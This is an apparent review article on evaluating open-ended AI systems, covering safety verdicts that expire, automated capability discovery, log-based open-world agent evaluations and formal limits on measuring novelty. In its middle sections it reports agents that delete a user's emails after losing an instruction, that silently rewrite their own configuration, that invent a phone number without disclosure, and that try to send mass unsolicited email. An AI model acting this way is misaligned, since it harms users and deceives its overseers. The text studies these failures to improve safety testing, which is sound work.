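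Experience with living things is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations, but they propose experiments to measure how far people can control a search. In one, researchers would run a system for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies then produced similar things, testing one would give some information about the others. In another, researchers would mark some cells of a MAP-Elites grid as desirable and others as forbidden. The search would have to fill the desirable cells with good designs without ever finding a high-scoring design for a forbidden cell. Because someone has to describe the forbidden cells beforehand, this experiment would measure control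 only over known dangers.

### Safety verdicts that expire

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), an updated version of the 2025 paper, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue that a system judged safe today may not stay safe. They define the estimated risk of a future artifact, T, as its expected harm given what an observer knows after seeing t artifacts:

Rₜ(T) = E[harm of artifact T | observer's knowledge at time t]

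An artifact is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a chosen limit. A safety verdict fails when one future artifact is within the limit and a later one exceeds it. With a limit of 0.05, for example, the verdict would fail if an observer who had seen ten artifacts put the risk at 0.01 for the twentieth and 0.20 for the hundredth.

Both estimates use the same knowledge, so the formula covers only dangers the observer already expects. An observer who put both risks at 0.01 and was wrong about the hundredth artifact would see no reason for concern.

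Hughes and colleagues' definition requires an open-ended system to keep producing artifacts that are increasingly hard to predict. Sheth and colleagues conclude that nobody can know at the start whether a system that makes scientific discoveries will eventually find, say, a dangerous biological agent. Unpredictable artifacts need not be harmful, though, and a system could meet the definition by composing ever stranger music. Unpredictability also makes failures harder to trace, because a small change early in a run can have large effects later.

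Some existing agents have failed in similar ways, although they were not fully open-ended. One used OpenClaw, a program for running agents over long periods, and was told to ask its user before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software shortened it and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A test on the first day could have missed both problems.

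Sheth and colleagues therefore want safety testing to continue for as long as a system runs. Benchmarks would change with the system, for example by adding harder tasks or new criteria as its abilities grew. Red teams, testers who try to provoke failures, would probe the whole process as it unfolded instead of a single finished model.

These are directions for research. A changing benchmark has the same drawback as POET's changing obstacle courses, because a new score may reflect a change in the tests instead of the system. Repeating old tests would help show whether the system had changed, but only for dangers that testers knew about when they wrote those tests.

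### Tests that a model invents

Writing new tests by hand for as long as a system runs would take a lot of work. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) used a language model to write them instead. A "scientist" model invents tasks and a "subject" model attempts them. The same model can fill both roles.

1. The scientist reads a random sample of tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!"
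2. It writes a new family of tasks as Python code, with instructions and a method of scoring. The code checks answers that have one correct solution, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
3. It checks how easily the subject solves the tasks and adjusts their difficulty.
4. It compares the new family with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is interestingly new.
5. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times. The program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails, and adds the tasks to the archive.

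Afterwards, another program groups the tasks by topic, and the scientist writes a report on the most surprising results.

When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, filled both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online. But when asked to reverse the word order of a sentence, capitalize each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog".

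Human raters considered 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers matched the automatic scores with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect:

F1 = 2 × passed by both / (2 × passed by both + passed by judge only + passed by people only)

For example, if the automatic judge and the people both passed 86 answers, the judge alone passed 18 and the people alone passed 10, F1 would be 172/200, or 0.86. The judge passed slightly too many answers, and it agreed less with people on very difficult tasks, where a surprising new ability would be most likely to appear.

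One of the published successes, which Lu and colleagues present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning by GPT-4o, is doubtful. The task was to identify a solid object from descriptions of its front, side and top views. Taken literally, the descriptions give a front view 7 units tall (a square of 4 with a triangle of 3 on top) and a side view 5 units tall, so no object fits both. GPT-4o answered that the object was a pyramid with a height of 3 units and a total height of 5.

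The choice of scientist also limits what the method can find. As the scientist, Claude Sonnet 3.5 invented 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, in 46 groups. These covered most of the same areas as GPT-4o's own tasks and some that GPT-4o had missed, and their subjects were more abstract and unusual. In one task, GPT-4o had to write a cipher using the names of colors but used animals instead. The totals are hard to compare, because each scientist decided which of its own tasks were new enough to keep.

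Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist produced similar collections of tasks. This makes the results more reliable, but it also suggests that running the same scientist again would not find the tasks it missed. About 20 percent of its proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds, so its list was incomplete. Lu and colleagues recommend using several models as scientists. This should help, but language models often produce similar ideas, so several may miss the same danger.

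The tasks found also depend on which model is the subject. Lu and colleagues gave the 1,330 tasks to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, which succeeded almost only on tasks where GPT-4o had. But when they ran the whole process again with Llama as the subject, the scientist found 1,395 tasks adapted to Llama, including a logic puzzle on which it repeated the same argument until it ran out of space. Reusing an archive of tasks makes it easier to compare models, while running the process again for each model is more likely to reveal that model's own weaknesses.

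Each of these tasks consisted of one written request and one answer, so none could have revealed a problem like the forgotten email instruction, which appeared only after the agent had been working for a long time.

### Long runs studied through their logs

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) recommends studying a few long, realistic tasks in depth. An *open-world evaluation* typically involves work that would take a person days or weeks, often with real websites, customers or money. Researchers judge the agent's performance mainly by reading logs of its actions. They may also help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. On a benchmark, an agent that gets stuck on a CAPTCHA fails.

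In the first experiment, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, and had a virtual computer and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers told it that this was an evaluation, and rehearsed twice without submitting anything. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

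A pass-or-fail score would have recorded only the approval, but the logs recorded five human interventions. Four were unavoidable, as Apple, for example, prevents software from approving certain security prompts. The fifth was needed because the agent had lost track of login details it already had. The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form without telling anybody, which the researchers discovered only when they reviewed the logs.

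The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent cut the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour by delegating the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, although nobody had asked it to save money. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing.

The most important finding for safety is that the agent dishonestly invented a phone number and still passed. The experiment is evidence that researchers can find unexpected behaviour by reading logs, but because the task had a fixed goal, publication, it doesn't show that they can test a fully open-ended system this way. AI Village comes closer to such a test. Its agents have their own computers and a shared chat, and spend long periods on broad goals such as raising money for charity. At one point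 they tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

Such close study lacks much of what makes benchmarks useful. With only a run or two per agent, an agent that usually fails may succeed by luck, and luck can matter more than the difference between two models, so the results cannot be used to rank them. The test cannot be repeated exactly a year later because the internet will have changed, and a future agent may even find a description of the earlier run. Logs can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so reviewers can easily miss something. Reviewers also have to decide which interventions count against the agent, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge they did when they blamed a crash on the software instead of the agent.

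They recommend stating beforehand what a success would show, recording every intervention, reporting costs and publishing the logs. Publishing the logs lets other people check the analysis, though it doesn't make a run repeatable. They can also ask questions nobody had thought of when the run began, which is especially useful for an open-ended system.

### The argument about unknown unknowns

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that better tests would not be enough, because the usual ways of training AI systems neglect events that nobody can anticipate. They call such unpredictability *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. People can estimate the probability of each outcome when they face risk, as in a game of dice, but under Knightian uncertainty they cannot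 even list the outcomes. For example, before the wheel existed, nobody could have estimated the chance that someone would invent it.

The main target of their criticism is reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards. The agent usually learns to maximize the average of this sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004 percent of its value, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid a distant disaster. The standard theory also assumes that the world stays the same after training.

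Developers try to imagine what could go wrong and add those situations to the training, an approach Lehman and colleagues call *anticipate-and-train*. Evolution instead works by *diversify-and-filter*. It produces many species with different ways of living, and unforeseen events eliminate some of them. European zebra mussels thrived in North America's Great Lakes although they had not evolved for that environment in particular, but Lehman and colleagues doubted that a self-driving car trained only in the United States could drive in Britain. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) agrees, and recommends ordinary optimization for well-defined problems and open-ended search for unforeseen ones.

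Developers also cannot rely on a network to generalize correctly from its training. Suppose an agent has learned to recognize edible mushrooms by the size and thickness of their caps. An unfamiliar species might have similar caps and still be deadly, so the sensible choice is not to eat it.

The evidence from evolution is somewhat one-sided, because people notice the invasive species that succeed and rarely those that die soon after arriving. Diversify-and-filter also works by letting failures happen, which is unacceptable for cars on public roads. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different agents in simulation and discarding those that fail on unusual cases written by people or language models. Those cases would have the same blind spots as the tasks in automated capability discovery.

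Another objection is that large language models already handle many requests that nobody anticipated. Lehman and colleagues reply that the training data are so broad that most requests resemble something in them, and that the remaining failures show what is missing. One of their examples was ARC, a set of puzzles designed to require skills that training data barely cover, though they acknowledge that it had stumped language models only until recently. They could answer that a published test is no longer unknown, since developers can prepare for it. But they could say the same of any test that models pass, which makes their claim hard to refute.

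### Attempts at a formal treatment

Some economists reject Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues respond that a caveman with no concept of a computer had no basis for estimating when someone would invent the graphics processor.

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models such uncertainty mathematically, using an agent whose awareness of its environment grows over time. The paper proves a limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning, which is competitive with the limits for methods that never face unknown unknowns.

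*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism picks new probabilities at every step, so past results don't help predict the next ones. An ordinary Bayesian agent must first assume how likely each value is, and its choice can depend on that assumption. The paper's agent picks the second machine because its worst-case probability is higher, at 0.4 rather than 0.3.

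Taking a third approach, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, want language models to reduce their uncertainty by asking questions or looking things up. They measure the value of an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty:

information gain = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

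In their example, a baker asks family members to rate cakes in order to find out whether they prefer vanilla, almond, lemon or coffee.

These proposals weaken the claim that formal methods must ignore Knightian uncertainty. But in the last two examples, somebody has listed the possibilities in advance. The slot machines can only pay or not pay, and the baker cannot discover that the family would have preferred an unlisted option, such as cardamom.

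Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how well a system copes with the unforeseeable seems almost paradoxical. One of their suggestions is to train competing models on data in the order in which people produced it, using each new period to test what the models learned from earlier ones. An evaluator could do something similar by freezing a system and testing it a year later on tasks that did not exist when its training ended. The evaluator would not have to predict those tasks, but would have to wait a year for the results, which would cover only the new tasks that appeared in that time.

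## Whether any measure fixed in advance can be enough

A measure fixed before a run cannot use anything people learn afterwards. Better design might correct some failures, such as the embeddings that counted meaningless gray patterns as variety. But several researchers argue that no design could succeed, because nobody can name the right variables in advance, because the verdict depends on who is judging, or because a finite run cannot show that a system will never stop producing new things.

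### Variables that nobody can name beforehand

Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty*, judge novelty against a model of the system and a *metamodel*, which sets out what kinds of thing a model can contain. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) explains their three levels:

- *Variation* is a new instance of something already in the model.
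- *Innovation* adds a new type, relationship or behavior to the model.
- *Emergence*, later renamed *transformation*, adds a new kind of concept to the metamodel.

Suppose a model of Picbreeder describes each image as a network of functions from a fixed list. Making another image from those functions is variation, and adding a new function to the list would be an innovation. If images began to react to one another, that might be a transformation, provided the metamodel had no concept of interaction. By this definition, a system is open-ended only if it keeps producing innovations and transformations. Each one enlarges the space of possibilities, but exploring the enlarged space is again only variation.

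Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham apply this idea to measurement in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*. Every measure relies on a model of the system, and an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, which the measure will miss. Their example is Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of code meet and copy one another. Some strings become parasites, which are copied by others but copy nothing in return. As Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) recount in the *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Stepney and Hickinbotham began with a general measure of evolutionary activity, then wrote specific measures for the innovations they found in the arms race with the parasites. They conclude that researchers should focus on the mechanisms behind open-endedness instead of only trying to quantify it.

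Biologists face a similar problem when they predict evolution. *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit on the predictability of evolution* (2011) observes that many models consider a small set of genotypes, chosen from past or present patterns. These models can predict evolution well in the short term but must fail once evolution produces genotypes outside the set.

A fixed description can record new artifacts. Any digital picture of a given size is a list of pixel values, and any program is a string of bits, however original it is. The argument shows only that it is hard to say beforehand which patterns in this data will matter. That is enough to undermine measures such as a grid with hand-written axes or a count of components chosen before the run.

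A measure might avoid the problem by revising its own categories, as patent examiners revise their codes. But examiners do this after seeing the inventions, so their list is not fixed in advance. If a program did the revising, its rule for when to add a category would be fixed instead. A sensitive rule would add a category for every burst of static, while a strict one would put a real innovation in an existing category. Stepney (2021), in *Modelling and measuring open-endedness*, applied a simple model of open-endedness to itself and found that this expanded the concept. Automatic revision therefore moves the fixed part from the categories to the rule for revising them, much as the Red Queen Gödel Machine moved its fixed objective from the papers to the reviewers.

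Part of the argument is also true by definition. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) defines open-endedness as a system's capacity to reconstruct, among other things, the variables and measurements that define its own future viability. No fixed list of variables can fully describe such a system, but whether and how soon a given system behaves this way is an empirical question. A measure that works for the first 10,000 artifacts may be all a researcher needs.

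### Verdicts that depend on the observer

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge the worry that if open-endedness depends on an observer, there may be no objective fact about whether a system has it. For example, an expert may keep learning from the Go program AlphaZero as its strategies get stronger, while an oracle that already knows the perfect strategy, and predicts only how well each version will do against that strategy, is never surprised. They associate the worry about objectivity with a 2016 workshop talk by Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros on the role of subjectivity.

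Hughes and colleagues reply first that a claim becomes objective once somebody fixes the observer. This seems right, since a publisher can test whether a book suits ten-year-olds even though the answer depends on the children. But researchers can still dispute which observer to choose, so two of them can both measure correctly and disagree about whether a system is open-ended.

Their second reply is that reasonable observers might converge. They suggest treating an observer as reasonable if its predictions eventually approximate *Solomonoff induction*. This ideal method bases its predictions on every program that could have produced the data so far, and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. Observers who use different programming languages start with different weights, but enough data outweighs the difference.

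This kind of convergence would help less than it seems to. No computer can carry out full Solomonoff induction, and eventual convergence has no deadline, so two observers may still disagree at the end of any actual run. Even if they agree on every prediction, they may disagree about which errors matter, because Solomonoff induction does not supply a loss function.

*Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2020) reports that Stringmol's self-modifying code lets the system exploit some of its novelties, while only outside observers notice others. A researcher could test whether the system uses a new feature by removing it and checking whether the strings that used it do worse. This would make evaluation depend less on taste, but it would exclude anything that people value and the system does not use, such as the skull on Picbreeder.

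### What a finite run can show

The novelty condition holds if, however far a run has gone, some later artifact will be harder to predict than any so far. Suppose an observer's losses on the next four artifacts are 3, 6, 5 and 9. If the losses then keep rising to 10, 11, 12 and beyond, the condition holds for that observer's current knowledge, but if they stay at 9 forever, it fails. An evaluator can't tell which will happen from the first four losses, or even from the first million. Even a long plateau cannot refute the condition, because the next artifact may set a new record.

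Other claims are easier to test. The table assumes that researchers can repeat the run often enough to estimate average losses accurately.

| Claim | Can finite runs confirm it? | Can finite runs refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| A harder artifact always lies ahead | No | No |
| A longer history always improves predictions | No | Yes |
| Every block of 500 artifacts, without end, sets a new record | No | Yes |
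| Each of the first ten blocks of 500 sets a new record | Yes | Yes |

Scientists accept many general laws that finite data cannot confirm, partly because the data could have refuted them. A deadline, such as requiring something new within every 500 artifacts, makes the claim of endless novelty refutable too. But a system that innovates forever at an ever slower rate will eventually fail this test.

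Proof can sometimes replace observation, as it did for the random walk, but no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will keep producing new output. For example, a system could print 1, 2, 3 and so on while it runs another program, P, one step at a time, and repeat its last number forever if P halts. It would then keep printing new numbers only if P never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this question is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can answer it for every P.

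### Results that link open-endedness to undecidability

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove a more specific result. They assume a deterministic system with infinitely many possible states, whose rule and starting state are completely known and which a computer could run. The system counts as adapted at a given moment if a short program can work out the environment from its current state:

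K(environment | state) ≤ ε

K is the length in bits of the shortest such program, and ε is a chosen limit. For instance, an organism might be adapted if simple rules turn its genes into the coordinates of its food.

Under one definition, a system is open-ended if its complexity keeps reaching new highs. Complexity is commonly measured as the length of the shortest program that produces an object, but by that measure a program that lists every string in order would qualify. *Strong* open-endedness therefore has two further requirements: complexity must not keep falling back significantly, and the measure must give random strings a low value. One such measure is *sophistication*, which splits a short description of an object into a program that captures its structure and an input that supplies the random details, then counts only the length of the program.

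By the theorem, if a system's adapted states show strong open-endedness, no algorithm can calculate when all of them will occur. A corollary is that any algorithm can find only a limited number of those times. To see why, suppose a program could calculate the time of the i-th adapted state for every i. That program and the number i would together describe the i-th adapted state. Most numbers have no pattern in their digits, so i would usually count as random detail. The structural part of the description would grow at most in proportion to log log i, which is only about 5 when i is a trillion. Complexity would therefore keep falling back to low values, which contradicts strong open-endedness.

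The theorem shows that strongly open-ended systems must be undecidable, but not that undecidable systems are open-ended. It also assumes unlimited memory. The paper's only example adapts Gregory Chaitin's model of evolution, which searches for the programs that run longest before halting, and no computer could follow its rule.

The following argument, which is not from the paper, suggests that no computable system in a computable environment can show strong open-endedness across all its adapted states. Only finitely many programs are short enough to satisfy the limit ε. A computer could simulate the system and its environment and try all of these programs on every state, giving each program more and more time. This search would eventually find every adapted time, though not in order. By the corollary, no such search is possible for a strongly open-ended system. If so, the theorem shows more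 about how demanding the definition is than about any software that people could run.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) derives a related limit, concluding that a system with a fixed state description, transition mechanism and starting condition cannot generate a history containing irreducible new information. For a deterministic program, this is because "run this program for t steps" describes its whole history, and writing down t takes only about 40 bits for a trillion steps. A short program can still list new strings forever, so the limit does not rule out novelty. The reasoning also does not cover a system that keeps receiving random numbers or requests from people.

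López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, take the 2016 theorem as a reason to experiment with mechanisms loosely related to undecidability. A random Boolean network consists of nodes that are on or off, each with a random rule for responding to certain other nodes. The researchers score how long a network stays in repeating cycles, and how long those cycles are:

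Ω(T) = (1/T²) × Σ dⱼkⱼ

T is the number of steps, dⱼ is the time spent in episode j, and kⱼ is the length of its cycle. A network that spends 40 of 100 steps in a cycle of 5 states and 50 in a cycle of 8 scores (200 + 400)/10,000 = 0.06. A network that changes randomly all the time scores close to zero because it never stays in any pattern. The score of a network stuck in one cycle also approaches zero as T grows.

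Each network had 100 nodes and ran for a million steps. When all nodes updated together, occasional random switching between sets of rules scored highest in sparsely connected networks. Rules that depended on whether any or all of certain other nodes were on scored highest in densely connected ones. With uneven wiring and a random update order, the switching networks scored almost zero.

These experiments do not test undecidability. A network of 100 nodes has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so one could in principle work out the whole future of any deterministic version. The researchers show that Ω(T) can never exceed 2¹⁰⁰/T for such a network, so its score falls to zero as T goes to infinity. They therefore present Ω as a measure for finite runs, and acknowledge that their version fixes the variables in advance and cannot capture the appearance of new ones.

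### Comparing a run with an isolated system

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2017) replaces the requirement that a system never stop evolving with a finite threshold. A row of w cells, each 0 or 1, has 2ʷ possible states. If the row is isolated and follows one fixed deterministic rule, it must return to an earlier state within 2ʷ steps and then repeat itself. The paper calls this limit the Poincaré recurrence time. Part of a larger system shows *unbounded evolution* if its sequence of states, or of rules, takes longer than this to repeat. It shows *innovation* if no isolated system of the same size could produce its sequence of states under a fixed rule. An open-ended system must do both.

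Two cells, for example, have four possible states and a limit of four steps. One rule counts up in binary, from 00 to 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. Another flips the first cell. Something outside the two cells determines which rule applies next.

| Step | State | Next rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | Count up |
| 1 | 01 | Count up |
| 2 | 10 | Flip first cell |
| 3 | 00 | Flip first cell |
| 4 | 10 | Count up |
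| 5 | 11 | Count up |
| 6 | 00 | The sequence starts again |

The sequence takes six steps to repeat, so it passes the first test. It also passes the second test, because 00 leads to 01 the first time and to 10 the second time, which cannot happen under one fixed rule. The pair of cells is therefore open-ended by this definition, although it will repeat the same six steps forever.

The two cells exceed their limit only because something else keeps track of the schedule. Three more cells could do that, but the whole five-cell system would have 32 states and would have to repeat within 32 steps. Adams and colleagues accept the consequence that only a part of a larger system can be open-ended.

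In the experiments, rows of three to seven cells switched among 256 simple rules. The choice depended on the row's state and rule together with its environment, on the environment alone, or on chance. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that passed both tests, which no row with a fixed rule did.

| Cells in row | Own state and equal-sized environment | Own state and environment 2.5 times larger | Environment alone | Chance |
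|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

Adams and colleagues conclude that only rules that depend on the row's own state keep producing open-ended behavior as systems grow. Open-ended behavior did decline less in those rows than in the others, and larger environments always helped. But even with the largest environments, the share of rows showing it fell from 28 to 5 percent, and tests at five very small sizes are little basis for predicting what happens in large systems.

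The threshold also soon becomes impossible to reach. It doubles with every added cell, so a row of 300 cells would have to run for about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. For large systems, Adams and colleagues suggest counting how often the rule changes. In their small systems, this count rose with the recurrence time. They leave open how long researchers would have to observe a large system for the count to be reliable.

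### Comparisons over a stated horizon

Researchers can still compare two systems over, say, their first 10,000 artifacts, even though watching a finite run cannot certify endless innovation and no program can give the right verdict on every system. Because the comparison depends on the observer, they need to name the observer and the loss. They could also use several observers and check whether the same system comes out ahead each time.

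A comparison like this can still miss a new kind of artifact. For example, if both systems make pictures and system B unexpectedly starts to animate them, a measure of single frames will miss the change. Somebody who examines system B's archive can notice it, write a measure of movement and apply it to both archives. Channon and colleagues likewise see a need for measures made for particular systems, alongside generally accepted ones that researchers can apply to many systems. They also describe Mark Bedau's proposal to compare a set of measures across a set of model systems and use the results to refine both.

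A measure written after looking at B's archive will tend to favor B, so the researchers should also apply it to new runs of both systems. If B animates its pictures again, that is evidence of what such systems tend to do. If it doesn't, the animation may have been luck, and the researchers can report it as a discovery without claiming that B is generally more inventive.
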